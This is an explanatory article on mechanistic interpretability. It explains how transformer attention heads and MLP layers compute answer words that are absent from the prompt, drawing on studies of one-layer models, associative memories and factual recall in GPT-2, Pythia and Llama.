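# How transformers produce a word for a concept that is not in the prompt, and where they compute it

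## What turns a prompt into a next word, and why can that word be new?

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind nearly all of today's large language models, including GPT, Claude and Gemini. Given a text, it computes a probability for every word or piece of a word that could come next. A program picks one of these, adds it to the end of the text and runs the network again. The developers know every arithmetic operation in this process because they wrote the code, but they can't tell from the code why a particular prompt leads to a particular word, because that depends on billions of numbers set during training. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to find out by analyzing the parts of the computation.

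A capable model continues "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is" with "German", a word that is not in the prompt. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a study of Anthropic's Claude models, uses the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The answer is "8", and reaching it seems to require the idea of a spider, though the word "spider" is in neither the prompt nor the answer.

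### From text to vectors

Language models read and write tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, studied two older models, GPT-2 and GPT-J, each with a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. Common words usually have their own token, while rarer names are split into several. One of their prompts, "The mother tongue of Pietro Mennea is", has the same form as the Merkel example, and the sprinter's name is split into the four tokens "Piet", "ro", "Men" and "nea". Answers can also be split, so a model may produce "Wash" before completing "Washington". For simplicity, suppose that the Merkel prompt becomes seven tokens, one for each word.

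The model first looks up each token in an embedding matrix, a table with one row of numbers per vocabulary entry. This gives seven vectors of $d$ numbers each, where $d$ ranges from hundreds in small models to tens of thousands in large ones. At this point the vector at "Merkel" holds little more than the token's identity.

Everything that follows consists of adding to these vectors. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, popularized the name "residual stream" for the running total at each position. Every layer takes its input from the residual stream and adds its output back in, and what one layer adds stays there unless a later layer cancels it. Each numbered layer has two parts, an attention layer and then an MLP layer (for "multilayer perceptron"). In notation close to that of Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on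 the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, the vector $x_i$ at position $i$ passes through layer $\ell$ in two steps:

$$x_i^{\text{mid}} = x_i^{\ell-1} + \sum_{h=1}^{H} \text{head}_i^{\ell,h}$$

$$x_i^{\ell} = x_i^{\text{mid}} + \text{MLP}^{\ell}(x_i^{\text{mid}})$$

$H$ is the number of attention heads in the layer. The formulas leave out normalization, a rescaling of the vector that modern models perform before each of the two parts. Designs also vary slightly. GPT-J, for example, runs the attention layer and the MLP layer side by side on the same input. But *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, still uses the additive structure as its basic schematic of a transformer.

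### What attention does and what the MLP does

An attention head moves information from one position to another. For the position $i$ that it is updating, the head computes

$$\text{head}_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, x_j W_{OV}, \qquad a_{ij} = \underset{j \le i}{\text{softmax}}\left(\frac{x_i W_{QK}\, x_j^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_h}}\right)$$

where $d_h$ is the head's internal dimension, often 64 or 128. Softmax is a function that turns any list of scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. The formula on the right gives the attention pattern: how much position $i$ draws on each position $j$. The formula on the left gives what the head then adds to the residual stream.

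$W_{QK}$, the QK circuit (for "query-key"), compares the vector at the current position with the vector at each candidate source to set the attention pattern. $W_{OV}$, the OV circuit (for "output-value"), transforms the vector at the source into the head's contribution. Suppose a head at "is" puts 0.8 of its attention on "Merkel" and spreads the rest over the other tokens. The head then adds 0.8 times the OV-transformed "Merkel" vector, plus small amounts from the other tokens. If a different prompt produced the same vector at "Merkel" and the same 0.8, the contribution from "Merkel" would be identical, however the 0.8 arose. Elhage and colleagues illustrate this separation with a thought experiment on attention-only models. If you run the model once, record all the attention patterns, and run it again with those patterns frozen, the output scores on the second run are a linear function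 of the input tokens, so all of the nonlinearity was in the choice of where to attend.

The condition $j \le i$ means that a position can receive information only from itself and earlier positions. For example, "Merkel" can receive information from "Angela", but not the reverse. Only the position of "is" can receive information from the whole prompt.

An MLP layer works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by one matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function $g$ to every number in the result, and multiplies by a second matrix:

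$$\text{MLP}(x) = g(x W_{\text{in}})\, W_{\text{out}} = \sum_u n_u\, w_u$$

The numbers $n_u$ are the activations of the layer's neurons, and $w_u$ is the row of $W_{\text{out}}$ that belongs to neuron $u$. Each neuron responds to some pattern in the incoming vector and adds its fixed vector $w_u$ in proportion to that response. An MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions. Researchers studying factual recall often look for stored knowledge in the MLP weight matrices.

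The MLP processes each position separately, so only attention can move information between positions. Any information about Merkel that affects the prediction at "is" must pass through at least one attention head.

### From the last vector to a word

After the last layer, the model uses only the vector at the final position, here the one at "is", to predict the next token. It multiplies this vector by the unembedding matrix, which has one column for each token in the vocabulary. The result is a list of scores, the logits. *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (2025) writes out the formula for a single token: the logit $z_t$ is the dot product of the final vector $x$ with that token's column $u_t$. Softmax then turns logits into probabilities:

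$$z_t = x \cdot u_t, \qquad P(t) = \frac{e^{z_t}}{\sum_v e^{z_v}}$$

The output can be new because the sum in the denominator runs over the entire vocabulary. "German" and "banana" each have a column in the unembedding matrix whether or not they occur in the prompt, so both get a logit and a probability above zero at every step. The calculation doesn't check whether a token has already appeared. To repeat a word from the prompt, the model has to give it a high logit, just as it would for any other word.

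What needs explaining is why the right absent word wins. The formulas make the question fairly precise. The log of the ratio between two probabilities equals the difference between the two logits, so

$$\ln \frac{P(\text{German})}{P(\text{English})} = x \cdot (u_{\text{German}} - u_{\text{English}})$$

If the logit for "German" is 2 higher than the logit for "English", "German" is about 7.4 times as probable. To make "German" the most probable next word, the layers have to produce a vector at "is" that has a larger dot product with the column for "German" than with any of the other 50,000 or so columns.

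Elhage and colleagues consider a transformer with no layers, which embeds the current token and immediately unembeds it. At best, this model can learn which tokens tend to follow which, for instance that "Obama" often comes after "Barack". That is enough to produce a word that is not in the prompt. But the model would give the same probabilities for the Merkel prompt and the spider prompt, because both end in "is". A transformer needs its layers to answer "German" to one and "8" to the other.

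Because the final vector is a sum, its logits are sums too. As Ferrando and colleagues show, the logit for "German" splits into one term from the original embedding of "is", one from each attention head and one from each MLP layer:

$$z_t = x^0 \cdot u_t + \sum_{\ell,h} \text{head}^{\ell,h} \cdot u_t + \sum_{\ell} \text{MLP}^{\ell} \cdot u_t$$

Every term in the sum comes from the final position, so we can measure how much a given head there directly raised the score of "German". The split is exact only if we treat the scale factor in the last normalization as a constant. The sum also has no separate term for work done at other positions, such as an MLP layer's change to the vector at "Merkel", even if a head later carries the result to "is" and the answer depends on it.

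### Concepts as directions

The unembedding matrix assigns each token a direction in the residual stream, and the further the final vector extends along that direction, the higher the token's logit. Many researchers think that models represent concepts in general this way, including concepts with no single word for them. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) describes an activation vector as a weighted sum $c_1 v_1 + c_2 v_2 + \dots$, where each $v$ is a concept's direction and each $c$ is how strongly that concept is present. Neuronpedia, a website that catalogs such directions, lists one for Angela Merkel in the middle layers of GPT-2 small, the smallest version of GPT-2. The tokens it raises most are "Merkel" and "chancellor", followed by fragments of German names such as "mann" and "stein". "German" is not in the top ten, so identifying the person is not enough to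 produce the answer about her language. Some concepts may need more than one dimension. An essay in the Transformer Circuits Thread, an online interpretability journal, argues that this would require little change to most existing work, but that the field would have to start over if representations turned out not to be linear.

Superposition means that a model represents more concepts than it has dimensions. A space with $d$ dimensions has room for only $d$ directions at right angles to one another, but for far more that are nearly at right angles. Concepts stored this way interfere, so a strong presence of one looks like a faint presence of others. The interference does little harm if most concepts are absent most of the time. The Merkel direction in GPT-2 small, for example, is active on only 0.024% of tokens. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, a very small network had to represent five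 features in two dimensions. It kept only the two most important features when all five were usually present, but stored additional ones at overlapping angles when each was usually absent. This result is weak evidence of how far large models rely on superposition, but similar conditions hold in Claude's residual stream. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* assigns a direction to every token in the vocabulary, which already makes more directions than dimensions, and finds only about 25 of them meaningfully active at a time.

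For several years, superposition was also the standard explanation for why individual neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things. Work from late 2026 has weakened that explanation considerably. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* estimates that roughly 90% of neurons in the open model Qwen3-32B have one main role, counting positive and negative activations separately. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) found that most neurons in a related model have a single dominant role, though some mix concepts. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) looked at what neurons add to the residual stream rather than at what activates them. It found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. The residual stream is still crowded, though. Its individual coordinates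 have no special status, because one could rotate the whole space and adjust the weight matrices to match without changing the model's output.

### Weights, activations and the meaning of "where"

The weights are the numbers that training fixed: the embedding and unembedding matrices, the QK and OV matrices of every head, and the two matrices of every MLP layer. They are the same for every prompt. Activations are the values the model computes with those weights on a particular prompt, such as residual-stream vectors, neuron activations and logits. Many papers call the numbers $a_{ij}$ "attention weights", but they are activations, because the model computes them afresh for each prompt.

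Before anyone types the prompt, a model "contains" the fact about Merkel's mother tongue only in the sense that its weights will lead from this prompt to "German". No residual stream holds a vector for Merkel yet. Testing whether a fact is stored in the weights therefore requires a different method from testing whether a concept is present in the activations.

The question "where does the model compute 'German'?" can be about the token position where the information first appears, such as "Merkel" or "is". It can also be about the layer and component that produce the information, such as an attention head in layer 20 or an MLP in a much earlier layer. For a seven-token prompt, the 28 layers of GPT-J produce 7 × 28 = 196 residual-stream vectors, and findings often concern a region of this grid. Papers do not always distinguish position from component. *From Approximation to Emergence*, for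 instance, counts attention heads, neurons and residual-stream positions all as "components". An attention head also involves two positions, the one it draws from and the one it adds to.

Finally, it can be a question about which of the model's weights, its fixed numbers, make the difference. Knowing the position isn't enough to identify them, because the same MLP matrices act at all seven positions. Knowing the layer isn't enough either, because a single MLP layer has thousands of neurons. If researchers erase an MLP layer's output at "Merkel" during one run, the next prompt runs as before, but if they change the layer's weights, the change applies to every later prompt, including those unrelated to Merkel.

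## Can attention alone produce a word that is not in the prompt?

It can, even in a transformer with a single attention layer and no MLP layers. Elhage and colleagues studied such models because they are small enough to write out in full. If we leave out normalization and the information about token positions, the logit of token $t$ at position $i$ is

$$z_t = e_{s_i} \cdot u_t + \sum_h \sum_{j \le i} a^h_{ij}\, M^h_{s_j,\,t}, \qquad M^h = W_E\, W^h_{OV}\, W_U$$

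where $s_j$ is the token at position $j$, $e_{s_j}$ is its row in the embedding matrix $W_E$, and $W_U$ is the unembedding matrix. The first term is the transformer with no layers. The second term has one matrix $M^h$ for each attention head. This matrix is a table with a row for every possible source token and a column for every possible output token. Each entry is the number of logits the head would add to the output token if it put all of its attention on the source token.

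Suppose the prompt is "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of", a head at "of" puts 0.8 of its attention on "Eiffel", and the table entry from "Eiffel" to "Paris" is 5. The head adds 0.8 × 5 = 4 logits to "Paris". If the entry from "Eiffel" to "Rome" is 1, "Rome" gains only 0.8 logits, so the head multiplies the odds of "Paris" over "Rome" by $e^{3.2}$, or about 25. The link from "Eiffel" to "Paris" comes entirely from the weights, and the model never looks up an embedding for "Paris".

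With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, one such table has 2.5 billion entries. In GPT-2 small, each head's OV circuit is the product of two thin matrices with about 100,000 numbers in total, so training can't set each entry independently.

### What trained models put in the table

Elhage and colleagues describe these heads in terms of skip-trigrams, which consist of an earlier source token, a gap of any length, the current token, and the next token. The QK circuit links the current token to the source, and the OV table links the source to the next token.

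"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" reports a search for large entries in the weights of one-layer models, some of which produce new tokens. If "Israel" appeared earlier and the current token was "K", one head made "nes" more likely, which is the next piece of "Knesset", the name of Israel's parliament. Another case comes from the way tokenizers treat spaces. The name "Ralph" is often one token when it follows a space, but two tokens, "R" and "alph", when it follows an opening quotation mark. Some heads at "R" attended back to the one-token "Ralph" and made "alph" more likely. A human reader would see this as repetition, but the token "alph" was not in the prompt.

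Most of what they found was copying. One head attended to "perfect" from words such as "looks" and "provides", and the token it raised most was "perfect", followed by "super", "absolute" and "pure". A copying head has large entries on the diagonal of its table, where the source and output are the same token. A head that maps countries to capitals uses the same arithmetic, but its large entries are off the diagonal, for example in the row for "France" and the column for "Paris".

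Elhage and colleagues counted the copying heads using the eigenvalues of each head's table. An eigenvector is a weighted combination of tokens that the table maps to a multiple of itself, and the eigenvalue is that multiple. If the eigenvalue is positive, the tokens in the combination tend to raise their own scores. By this measure, 10 of the 12 heads in a one-layer model were mostly copying. A table can have only positive eigenvalues and still lower some tokens' own scores, so the measure doesn't prove that a head copies, but it agreed with what the researchers saw when they inspected the tables. These small models could produce words that weren't in the prompt with attention alone, but they used most of their attention to repeat words that were.

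### Combining several clues

The word "Eiffel" is enough for a model to predict "Paris", but with "France" the model also needs the relation, because the question could be about the country's capital, language or president. An attention layer can combine the subject with the relation by adding the two.

*Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories* (Nichani, Lee and Bietti, 2024) proved that attention alone is enough for a simple kind of factual recall. In the paper's task, each prompt contains one subject token and one relation token among noise tokens, and the model must output the matching answer. In the construction used for the proof, the QK circuits pick out the subject and the relation and ignore the noise. The OV circuits map each subject and each relation to the sum of all its possible answers. "France" therefore raises "Paris", "French" and the name of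 the president by one unit each, while "capital" raises "Paris", "Berlin", "Cairo" and so on. The model outputs "Paris" because it gets two units and every other word gets at most one.

This works because Nichani and colleagues assume that no two relations share an answer, so only one token can be on both lists. They also give every token a random embedding. These embeddings overlap slightly, so they need enough dimensions to keep the interference below the one-unit margin. Under these conditions, a single attention layer with no MLP reaches 100% accuracy if its number of parameters grows roughly in proportion to the number of facts.

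In small models trained on the task, the number of facts a model could store did grow linearly with its total number of parameters. In models that also had an MLP layer, moving parameters between the MLP and attention caused little loss of accuracy, as long as the attention part was large enough to find the subject and relation. In a simplified model with many more subjects than relations, training passed through a stage where the output depended on the relation alone. Because such a model has not yet learned to use the subject, it would answer a question about the capital of France with the capital of a random country. That answer is the right type of word and is not in the prompt, but it is usually wrong.

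The construction proves that suitable weights exist. Nichani and colleagues leave open whether large language models store facts in this way.

### Latent concept association

In the country example, someone has to write down which subject and relation go with which answer. In *Do LLMs dream of elephants (when told not to)?*, Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024) studied a looser task called latent concept association, in which every word in the context is a partial clue. Each token stands for a list of $m$ yes-or-no concepts, such as "is French" or "is a capital", so there are $2^m$ tokens. To make an example, they pick an answer at random and then draw context tokens from the rest of the vocabulary, with higher probability for tokens that share more concepts with the answer. In the noisy version, they draw some of the context tokens uniformly from the whole vocabulary instead. The model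 has to predict the answer from the context.

Their model has one attention layer, with no MLP and no residual connection. They prove that in the version without noise, some setting of its weights makes the error rate as small as one likes if the context is long enough. The attention in this construction is trivial, since the head attends equally to every token. All the work is in the value matrix, which plays the part of the OV circuit:

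$$W_{OV} = \sum_{t} \; \sum_{t' \in N_1(t)} e_{t'}^{\top} e_t$$

$N_1(t)$ is the set of tokens that differ from $t$ in exactly one concept. If the embeddings are at right angles to one another and have length 1, this gives a token-to-token table whose entries are 1 when the two tokens differ in exactly one concept and 0 otherwise.

Suppose there are three concepts and the answer is 000. The context contains 100, 010 and 001, each once. Each of these raises the three tokens that differ from it in one place. All three raise 000, so it scores 3. The tokens 110, 101 and 011 score 2 each, and the remaining tokens score 0. The model outputs 000, which it never read. (The head averages the scores instead of adding them up, which doesn't change the order.)

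If the value matrix is the identity, the head only copies, so the three context tokens score 1 each and the answer scores 0. Jiang and colleagues prove that a model with an identity value matrix and embeddings at right angles must make errors when the context consists of such one-concept neighbors.

A matrix used in this way is called an associative memory. It stores pairs of vectors as a sum of products, and multiplying it by one member of a pair retrieves the other. Jiang and colleagues tested whether training leads to such a memory by replacing the value matrices of trained models with ones built from the formula. Accuracy did not fall significantly, even with noise in the context. When they fixed the value matrix to the identity during training, accuracy dropped markedly for contexts of 64 tokens.

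The trained embeddings also encoded part of the association. When they had fewer dimensions than there were tokens, the overlap between two tokens' embeddings after training fell roughly linearly with the number of concepts on which the tokens differed. With such embeddings, a head that copies a token also raises the scores of related words, which may be why "perfect" raised the score of "super" in the one-layer model. When the researchers divided the tokens into two groups and drew the useful clues only from the answer's group, attention was no longer uniform and favored tokens from that group.

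Jiang and colleagues designed the task to explain a weakness of real language models. GPT-2 completed "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" with "Paris", but answered "Chicago" if the prompt began with "The Eiffel Tower is not in Chicago." Across a dataset of 21,919 factual prompts, adding a sentence such as "Do not think of Guam" made models more likely to rank the false answer above the true one, and repeating the sentence strengthened the effect. Copying explains some of this, but not why prepending "France" could push a model toward the false answer "French". The results fit the idea that each context word makes associated words more likely, regardless of what the sentence means. They are only indirect evidence about attention, because the models tested (GPT-2, Gemma and Llama 2) all have MLP layers as well.

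### Reading the table in large models

The table can be computed for any head in any model without running the model on a prompt. *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters* (Elhelo and Geva, 2024) does this for every head in six models, from GPT-2 xl to Llama 3.1 70B, and scores each head on token pairs from 20 relations, such as country to capital, word to antonym and English to French. A head's score for a relation is the share of pairs in which the target token is among the top entries in the source token's row, usually the top 10, or the top 25 for the Llama models. The paper counts a head as implementing a relation if it scores at least 15%, so a head can qualify while missing up to 85% of the pairs.

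They then compared the scores with what the heads did on prompts such as "This is a document about England". In Llama 3.1 8B, the correlation between the score from the weights and the score from the head's output was 0.85 for country to capital and 0.62 for country to language. It was lower for some other relations, such as word to last letter (0.36), which suggests that some heads do different things in different contexts.

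Elhelo and Geva also removed heads from Pythia 12B, an open model, by setting the heads' outputs to zero. They removed the highest-scoring heads first, up to a limit of 150, roughly a tenth of the model's heads. The table below gives the model's accuracy on prompts that require a relation.

| Relation | All heads | Without the relation's heads | Without random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country to capital | 0.97 | 0.00 | 0.95 |
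| Country to language | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.96 |
| Year to following year | 0.92 | 0.00 | 0.87 |
| Object to category | 0.78 | 0.39 | 0.68 |
| Copying | 1.00 | 0.68 | 1.00 |

Removing the country-to-capital heads barely changed accuracy on the control tasks (0.89 before, 0.90 after), so the damage was quite specific. It was less specific for some relations. Removing the heads that map adjectives to comparatives lowered accuracy on the control tasks from 0.92 to 0.63. In the Llama 3.1 models, accuracy on the target tasks often dropped less, but for 9 of 11 relations it still dropped more than accuracy on the control tasks, and more than it did when random heads were removed.

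These results mean that large models have heads whose weights map a word to a different, related word, and that the models need them. They don't mean that attention does the job alone in Pythia. The table assumes that the head reads the raw embedding of "France", but by the middle layers, where most of these heads are, earlier MLP layers have already changed the vector at that position. (How heads extract attributes from such enriched vectors is a separate matter.)

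Elhelo and Geva also looked for mappings they had not chosen in advance. For each of 2,224 heads in GPT-2 xl and Pythia 6.9B, they took the tokens that the OV circuit amplified most and asked GPT-4o whether the top outputs for those tokens formed a pattern. GPT-4o described a pattern for 62% of the heads. The share was 60% to 96% in the middle and upper layers and 20% to 60% in the early layers, probably because heads in the early layers work with information that doesn't correspond to output tokens. GPT-4o's answers about whether there was a pattern matched human judgments 80% of the time. One head mapped "day" to "month", "month" to "year" and "year" to "decade". Others completed fragments, such as "inhib" to "inhibition", or capitalized words.

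The table also leaves out the QK circuit, so it can't show when a head will use a mapping. Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) included both circuits in *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*. They split the inputs and outputs of every head in GPT-2 small into features with sparse autoencoders, which are small networks trained to rewrite a vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. They then derived skip-trigram rules from the weights, such as "a Canadian city, then later 'speaks', raises 'English'". One real feature in the first layer became active at "then" if "If" appeared earlier in the text.

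For most features, about 100 such rules were enough to predict fairly well when the feature was active. The test was easier than predicting activity in ordinary text, because it used only the 100 passages where the feature was most active and 100 where it was inactive. Features in later layers needed more rules, and the rules predicted their activity less well.

### What the softmax adds, and what it can't supply

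An attention head is linear once its attention pattern is fixed, so its response to a vector with a "France" part and a "capital" part is the sum of its responses to the two parts. It can't produce a response that occurs only when both are present. The current token can change how strongly the head weights a source, but not which outputs that source favors.

Elhage and colleagues found errors in their one-layer models that follow from this. If a single head makes "mind" more likely after "keep … in" and "bay" more likely after "keep … at", it also makes "bay" more likely after "keep … in" and "mind" more likely after "keep … at". Two heads can avoid these errors if one attends to "keep" only from "in" and the other only from "at". An article in the Transformer Circuits Thread describes a penalty on the weights that encourages this solution by favoring models that use separate heads for independent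 skip-trigrams.

Adding up clues has a harder limit. Suppose a model should continue "It is not hot, it is" with "cold" and "It is very hot, it is" with "hot", and should do the reverse if the adjective is "cold". Let $n$, $v$, $h$ and $c$ be the amounts that "not", "very", "hot" and "cold" add to the logit of "cold" minus the logit of "hot". The four prompts require

$$n + h > 0, \quad v + c > 0, \quad n + c < 0, \quad v + h < 0.$$

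The first two inequalities imply that $n + v + h + c$ is positive, and the last two imply that it is negative, so no fixed amounts can satisfy all four.

A one-layer model can nevertheless solve this task with two heads. Their OV circuits are still linear, but a high attention score for one token takes attention away from all the others. The first head attends almost entirely to "not" if it is in the prompt, and its OV circuit writes nothing for "not". Otherwise it attends to the adjective and copies it. The second head attends to "very" if it is in the prompt and writes nothing. Otherwise it attends to the adjective and raises the logit of its opposite. After "not hot", the first head writes nothing and the second raises the logit of "cold".

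Friedman and colleagues found this kind of competition in GPT-2 small. One feature became active at "com" after "://", at the end of a web address, but an earlier "twitter" drew attention away and suppressed the feature. They call this an absence rule, and found such rules for more than a quarter of the features in the first layer. Between 5% and 25% of the passages that matched a skip-trigram also contained a distractor like "twitter", and the features were less active in those passages on average. Each copy of a distractor that the researchers added to the start of a text reduced activation further. A few features also depended on how often a word occurred. Because of these effects, a list of skip-trigrams only approximates what an attention layer does.

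In principle, the softmax can supply everything that an MLP layer does. Huben and Morris (2023), in *Attention-Only Transformers and Implementing MLPs with Attention Heads*, showed how to build a neuron from a head. Let the head choose between its own position, with a score of 0, and an added "bias" token, with a score of $-x$, where $x$ is the neuron's input. The head then puts $1/(1+e^{-x})$ of its attention on its own position. If the OV circuit passes on $x$ from there and nothing from the bias token, the output is

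$$\frac{x}{1+e^{-x}},$$

which is SiLU, a common activation function for MLP neurons. But this requires one head for each neuron, and each head has to ignore every position except its own and the bias token. GPT-2 small has 12 heads in each layer and 3,072 MLP neurons, so replacing one of its MLP layers would take 3,072 extra heads. The proof rules out any claim that attention can't compute such functions. It doesn't suggest that ordinary models, with their few heads per layer, do so on a large scale. They have MLP layers, which can combine two clues nonlinearly at a single position.

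However many heads there are, the softmax can't create an association that is missing from the OV circuits. What a head in a one-layer model adds to a logit is a weighted average of table entries, so it can never exceed the largest entry among the tokens in the prompt:

$$\sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, M_{s_j,\,t} \;\le\; \max_{j \le i} M_{s_j,\,t}$$

The same holds for the difference between two logits. If no token in the Merkel prompt has a row with a higher value for "German" than for "English", no attention pattern will make the head raise the "German" logit more than the "English" one.

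## How do the MLP layers supply knowledge that the prompt lacks?

The MLP layers at the "Merkel" position can add information about her to the vector there before a later attention head carries it to "is", so the head isn't limited to the raw embedding of "Merkel". An MLP layer takes in only the vector at its own position, so any knowledge it adds has to come from its weights. A standard MLP layer has about $8d^2$ weights, compared with $4d^2$ for an attention layer.

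### Keys and values

Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, described each MLP neuron as one entry in a memory. ("Feed-forward layer" is another name for an MLP layer.) The neuron's input weights $k_u$ are the key, and the vector $w_u$ that it adds to the residual stream is the value:

$$\text{MLP}(x) = \sum_u g(x \cdot k_u + b_u)\, w_u$$

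The dot product measures how well the incoming vector matches the key. The nonlinear function $g$ then acts as a gate. The simplest choice is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, so a neuron whose match is too weak adds nothing. The constant bias $b_u$ sets how strong the match has to be. Geva and colleagues leave it out of their formula, while *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) includes it. Newer models such as Llama and Qwen compute the activation from two sets of input weights, but each neuron still adds a fixed vector multiplied by a single number.

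To find out what the keys match, Geva and colleagues sampled 10 of the 4,096 keys in each layer of a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text. For each key, they retrieved the 25 pieces of training text that activated its neuron most strongly and asked graduate students to look for patterns. The students found at least one pattern for every key. In the lower layers, these were mostly surface patterns, such as text ending in "substitutes". Keys in the upper layers more often matched a topic, such as television shows, even when the texts shared no obvious wording. The test covers only the strongest activations, so a neuron may also respond weakly to other things.

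The values were harder to interpret. The researchers used the unembedding matrix to find the token that each value raised most, then checked whether this token followed the text that most strongly activated the corresponding key. The two tokens almost never matched in layers 1 to 10. In the upper layers they matched up to 3.5% of the time, compared with the 0.0004% expected by chance. A typical input activated hundreds of neurons in each layer. In at least 68% of cases, the token that the whole layer raised most was not the top token of any single value, so the layer's prediction usually came from the sum of many values.

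*Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space* (Geva, Caciularu and colleagues, 2022) examined the top 30 tokens for each value instead of only the first. In GPT-2, annotators could assign 37% of these tokens to a recognizable concept, compared with 16% for random vectors. In the Wikipedia model, the figures were 55% and 23%. One value in GPT-2 promoted tokens such as "drinks", "coffee", "tea" and "sushi".

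Because logits add up, each neuron multiplies a token's probability by $e^{n_u (w_u \cdot u_t)}$ before softmax rescales the total to 1. A neuron can therefore raise or lower a word's score. In a 24-layer GPT-2, the most active neurons mostly raised scores. When a word became the model's final top choice, the 10 dominant neurons in that layer had each raised its score by 1.3 on average. When a word lost the top place, they had still raised its score by 0.1 on average, so it fell behind mainly because other words gained more. Increasing the weight of 10 value vectors also made GPT-2's text almost 50% less toxic.

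### Two clues in one neuron

A key can also require two clues at once, which is necessary for recognizing a full name. Suppose an early attention head has copied "Michael" into the vector at "Jordan", so the vector contains a "Michael" direction and a "Jordan" direction, each with strength 1. A neuron has a bias of −1.5, and its key has a dot product of 1 with each direction. Its value vector has a dot product of 8 with the unembedding column for "basketball".

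| Name | Sum of the clues | After subtracting 1.5 | After ReLU | Added to "basketball" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael Jordan | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 4 |
| Michael Smith | 1 | −0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Keith Jordan | 1 | −0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Keith Smith | 0 | −1.5 | 0 | 0 |

If a later head carries the result to the final position unchanged, "basketball" gains 4 logits, which multiplies its odds by about 55. The prompt contained "Michael" and "Jordan", but the link to basketball was in the neuron's output weights.

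Adding up the clues fails here for the same reason it fails with "not hot" and "very hot". The scores for "Michael Jordan" and "Tim Duncan" would have the same sum as the scores for "Michael Duncan" and "Tim Jordan".

*Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features* (Beckmann, 2026) uses an idealized version of this example to distinguish two operations. The MLP's first matrix combines the names into a "Michael Jordan" feature, and the second recalls what the model has learned about him. Beckmann acknowledges that the distinction may be only a matter of interpretation, since any matrix multiplication can be described as either operation.

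Using one neuron per athlete would be an inefficient way to store facts, but sharing a neuron between athletes causes errors. If the neuron's key also has a dot product of 1 with "Tim" and with "Duncan", the neuron becomes active for Tim Duncan, but also for Tim Jordan and Michael Duncan. A model could reduce such errors by using many neurons, each shared by a different group of athletes. The neurons' contributions to the right sport would then add up, and the errors would mostly cancel out.

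### Athlete facts in a real model

Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2023) tested this idea in *Fact Finding*, a series of posts about the open model Pythia 2.8B. They studied how the model recalls whether each of about 1,500 athletes plays baseball, basketball or American football. For athletes with two-token names, they narrowed the lookup to MLP layers 2 to 6 at the last token of the name. The input to these layers was the sum of a vector for the first name and a vector for the surname. A linear readout of the layers' output identified the right sport for 86% of the athletes in a filtered dataset. The team also tried to explain how the layers did this, but they say they mostly failed.

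They first hypothesized that individual neurons combine the two names, as in the example above, and directly add everything the model knows about the athlete. This would take only one step, so the five layers should not use one another's output. But when the team cut the connections between pairs of layers by replacing the signal with its average, performance dropped significantly, especially for connections from layer 2.

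The hypothesis also implies that the same neurons should matter for every fact about a person. The team found nine facts that the model knew about Michael Jordan and removed each neuron in turn. Different facts mostly depended on different neurons. The neurons' effects were moderately correlated for only one pair of facts, the year of his NBA draft and the year of an Olympic appearance.

A third test measured how much more strongly a neuron responds to a full name than its responses to the separate names would predict:

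$$E(\text{Michael Jordan}) - E(\text{Keith Jordan}) - E(\text{Michael Smith}) + E(\text{Keith Smith})$$

"Keith" and "Smith" stand for averages over many other names. The result is zero if the neuron responds linearly and positive if it responds only when both names are present. In the median case, only about 23% of the total effect came from neurons that combined the names themselves and sent their output directly to the attention head that reads the sport. Much of the rest passed through neurons whose input from earlier layers already combined the names. The team considers this strong evidence against the one-step hypothesis, but warns that the measurement involved many subjective choices.

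The second hypothesis is also false in its pure form. Under this hypothesis, the early layers would scramble each name into a vector unlike that of any other name, even one that shares a surname, and the later layers would look up the sport. If the early layers only scrambled names, a linear probe (a simple classifier trained on the activations) could not read the sport from their output. But the probe's accuracy improved fairly steadily from layer to layer, and it was right about 50% of the time even on the raw sum of the two names, compared with 33% by chance. The early layers also produced larger outputs for known names than for unknown ones.

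A weaker version may still be true. The team compared the average MLP output for two athletes with the average for the two invented names made by swapping their surnames. In a linear system, the averages would be identical. The trained layers went 60% to 70% of the way from that result to treating the swapped names as unrelated, compared with only 20% to 40% for layers with shuffled weights. The trained layers therefore separate names that share a part, but nobody has found a clean boundary between scrambling and lookup.

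One neuron in layer 5 was fairly easy to interpret. It was more active for a random baseball player than for a random other athlete about 89% of the time. Replacing its activation with the average raised the model's loss (its prediction error) on baseball players from 0.167 to 0.284. The neuron partly amplified a baseball signal already in its input, but it still distinguished baseball players from other athletes fairly well when the researchers removed that signal. Even this neuron was probably not only about baseball, since it was also active on the word "External" in the Wikipedia heading "External Links".

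More recent work has found single neurons with a much larger effect. *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (Yona, Barzilay and colleagues, 2026) searched seven models for neurons that respond consistently to one person or place across different prompts. In Qwen2.5-7B, the researchers tested the best candidate for each of 200 popular entities, and 99% of these candidates were in the first 6 of the model's 28 layers. The neuron they found for Obama was usually still the top candidate when they misspelled or rephrased his name.

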